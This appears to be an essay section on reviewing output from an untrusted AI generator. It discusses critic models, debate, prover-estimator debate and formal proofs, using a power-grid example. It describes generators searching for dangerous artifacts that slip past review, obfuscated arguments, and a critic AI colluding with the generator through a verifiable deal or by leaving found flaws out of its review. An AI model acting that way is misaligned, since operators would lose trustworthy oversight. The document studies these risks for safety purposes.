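The formula that software engineers use for two inspectors gives a total of about 60 for the first paper (11 × 11 / 2), which leaves about 40 that nobody found. Both numbers are probably too high, because the formula assumes that the two sides search independently, and they seem to have looked for different things.

Suppose a critic catches 70 percent of the dangerous grid lists that the engineers would miss. The generator can still predict everyone involved, as in the original calculation.

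| Who reviews the list | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---:|---:|
| Engineers alone | 39% | 99% |
| Engineers and a critic with the same blind spots | 39% | 99% |
| Engineers and the 70 percent critic, if they accept all its correct findings | 14% | 78% |
| Engineers and the 70 percent critic, if they accept half of them | 28% | 96% |

*Chance that the generator finds a dangerous list that gets past everyone.*

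A critic with different blind spots helps a lot against a small pool and less against a large one. Its findings help only if the engineers believe them, and false alarms make that less likely. For example, a review generated by Reviewer2 faulted the first paper for not explaining its computing costs, although the paper listed training times. If a critic raises a serious objection to 10 percent of safe lists and 70 percent of dangerous ones, and one list in a hundred is dangerous, the engineers will get about fourteen false alarms for every real one. After a few months, they may start dismissing the real ones too.

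### A critic can't use what nobody shows it

A critic can't see some flaws because the evidence for them is outside the work it is reviewing. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that looked up the cost of adding a second floor to a house and answered that its sources didn't include it. An AI judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the same judge also saw the sources, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot.

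The researchers tested how well three judges could tell whether statements agreed with their sources, with and without access to those sources. The score averages the share of bad statements flagged and the share of good ones left alone, so guessing gets 0.5. The best judge without the sources scored 0.587, and the worst judge with them scored 0.775, even though the judges' prices differed at least tenfold. Most of the numerical predictions the researchers had committed to in advance failed, but this difference is large.

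A critic that reads only the forty lines of the grid list has a similar problem. The list doesn't show that the clinic's batteries last three hours, or that "reserve capacity" includes a power station closed for repairs. Somebody has to supply the maps, equipment records and sensor manuals, and they need some idea of what might matter to choose them. Supplying too much seems safer than supplying too little. When the right source was mixed in with ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors the judges found fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

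A badly informed critic can also do harm if the generator revises its work in response. In one test, a model's first answers met 84 percent of their constraints. The share fell to 70 percent when the model revised them on the advice of a judge that hadn't seen the task, but rose to 87 percent when the researchers just told it to revise.

### An argument that is wrong somewhere

A single critic raises an objection and stops, but the generator may have an answer to it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game that continues the argument. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information.

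Each exchange narrows the dispute, so the person never has to judge the whole artifact. Suppose the critic claims the clinic can lose power for four hours. The generator answers that no line cuts power to the clinic's district for more than two hours. The critic says a second line can take effect directly after the first, the generator says a sensor reading prevents this, and the critic says the sensor is broken. An engineer can then check the sensor.

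The debaters need to narrow the dispute because the full argument may be too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that an AI may be able to check a conclusion in a few of its own steps, even when an argument that people could judge would take more steps than the AI could produce.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate with human debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano fixed several problems with the rules, but a dishonest debater could still often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated argument* problem and had no solution.

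The usual example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, splits the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so it has to guess which one to dispute. The dishonest debater then splits that range into ten more. If there is only one error to find, the honest debater has a one in a million chance of guessing correctly six times in a row.

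The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because a long, correct argument would look the same. A generator could therefore defend a dangerous artifact with an argument that the critic identifies as wrong but can't refute.

### Estimating where the error is

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) make the honest critic's task easier. The critic only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong, instead of finding the error.

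The *prover* splits its claim into parts, and the *estimator* assigns probabilities to them. The prover then picks a part whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. If the prover has the direction right, it earns a reward that depends on the size of the error. They repeat this on the chosen part until they reach something small enough for a person to judge.

Suppose one of ten parts is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can be certain that the whole claim is wrong while giving each part only a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that part the same way, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains almost nothing by confusing the estimator.

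A truthful prover can be sure of winning only if it can answer every question it raises and its argument is *stable*. If each part has at most a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, stability requires that

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \leq \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some fairly small number $\rho$. In the paper's example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are.

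The claim that all forty lines of the grid list are safe is much less stable. One bad line refutes it, so $\rho$ is 40. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of rounds. When $\rho$ equals the number of parts, the method saves no work over checking every part. This seems a serious limitation here, because one bad part is usually enough to refute a claim that an artifact contains no hidden danger.

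The method at least errs on the side of caution. If an argument is unstable, the estimator can still defeat a dishonest prover, although some true arguments also lose. But the theorem concerns average results over many questions, so it gives little assurance to an operator approving a single list from a generator that behaved well until that list. It also shows only that a good enough estimator exists. The proof constructs the estimator from the right answers, so training would have to find it some other way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors by human judges among the remaining problems.

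### Could the critic make a deal?

All this assumes that the critic wants to expose the generator. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently intelligent systems would cooperate with each other instead. In his example, people ask an AI that secretly wants paperclips to check a design by an AI that secretly wants staples. The designer doesn't have to know what the checker wants. It can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets the design through, and the checker can agree if it can verify the commitment. In a simpler version, the design contains the code for a new superintelligence that will divide everything between them, and a superhuman checker could see this but people could not.

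Christiano answered that such cooperation matters only if training has failed to produce a real critic. The scoring in debate supports him, since one debater gains only what the other loses, so they can't both gain points by cooperating. But an AI that wants something other than points, such as paperclips, may accept a lower score in return for more of it. The scoring therefore protects people only if training has made the critic care about winning.

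Yudkowsky's deal also requires abilities that he thinks human-level systems lack. His simpler version requires an artifact large enough to contain a superintelligence, and forty comparisons of sensor readings are too small for that. Two copies of one model may not need a deal, because if they share a goal, the critic only has to leave the flaws it finds out of its review.

An operator can partly test whether a critic reports dangers by submitting lists that contain known ones. A critic that doesn't report them is either incompetent or uncooperative, and the operator should replace it either way. The test doesn't work if the critic can tell the planted dangers from the generator's own.

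### Proofs that a machine can check

A proof checker has no goals, so nobody can bargain with it. To use one, someone first writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what a program must do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, in a formal language where each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker, a small program, checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and the AI will have to try again.

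A machine-checked proof replaces the reviewer's judgment about whether the artifact meets its specification, so the generator can no longer exploit that judgment. Even if the generator searched through ten million proofs, it would not find an invalid one that passes unless the checker has a bug. Making the proof confusing doesn't help either, because nobody has to read it.

Formal proofs that software is correct are rare because they take so much work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a C compiler that researchers proved correct in 2005, among the landmarks. CompCert's proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post about Dafny, a programming language designed for such work.

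AI could make formal verification take much less work. Kleppmann expects AI to bring it into the mainstream, and would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. The Dafny post describes a tool that uses language models to write some of the annotations that guide its verifier, which require logic that most developers haven't learned. But even a valid proof covers only the property it states. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size wouldn't cover larger inputs or show that the program computes the right answers.

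### Two hours in every six

A short list of simple comparisons should be fairly easy for these tools to check. Suppose the operator specifies the earlier rule, no more than two hours without power in any six-hour period. A verification program can consider every sequence of conditions that its model of the grid allows, including ones that have never occurred. It may prove that the list obeys the rule, or find a sequence in which the list breaks it. It would catch the two lines that together drained the clinic's batteries, without anyone having to read all 780 pairs of lines.

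The rule can still be the wrong one. Suppose the clinic's batteries last three hours and recharge at a steady rate, taking ten hours to fill from empty. Under one list, the district loses power for two hours, has it back for four, and then goes through the same cycle twice more. No six-hour period contains more than two hours without power, so the proof is valid.

| Event | Battery left at the start | Battery left at the end |
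|---|---:|---:|
| First two-hour cut | 3.0 hours | 1.0 hour |
| Four hours of power | 1.0 hour | 2.2 hours |
| Second two-hour cut | 2.2 hours | 0.2 hours |
| Four hours of power | 0.2 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Third two-hour cut | 1.4 hours | Empty after 1.4 hours |

A generator with access to the specification can search for harm that the specification permits. Proving that a list meets the specification may also lead engineers to read it less carefully. The proof relies on a model of the grid, so it inherits any mistake in that model, such as a sensor that measures something other than its name suggests.

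Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move to writing the specification, but he thinks this is much easier than writing a proof by hand. Wentworth has argued that stating what he wants from a program in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the program. Both can be right, since Kleppmann compares the specification with a proof and Wentworth compares it with the program. For the grid list, a complete account of what the operator wants could easily be longer than forty lines, and somebody would have to review that too. If the generator writes the specification, the engineers would again be inspecting an artifact from a system they don't trust.

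Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using formal proofs for mathematical claims and debate for the rest. The grid operator could similarly have the critic attack the specification instead of the list, by describing a sequence of cuts that obeys every rule and still hurts somebody. A critic with the battery manual could find the third cut, and the engineers could confirm the recharge time by calling the clinic.
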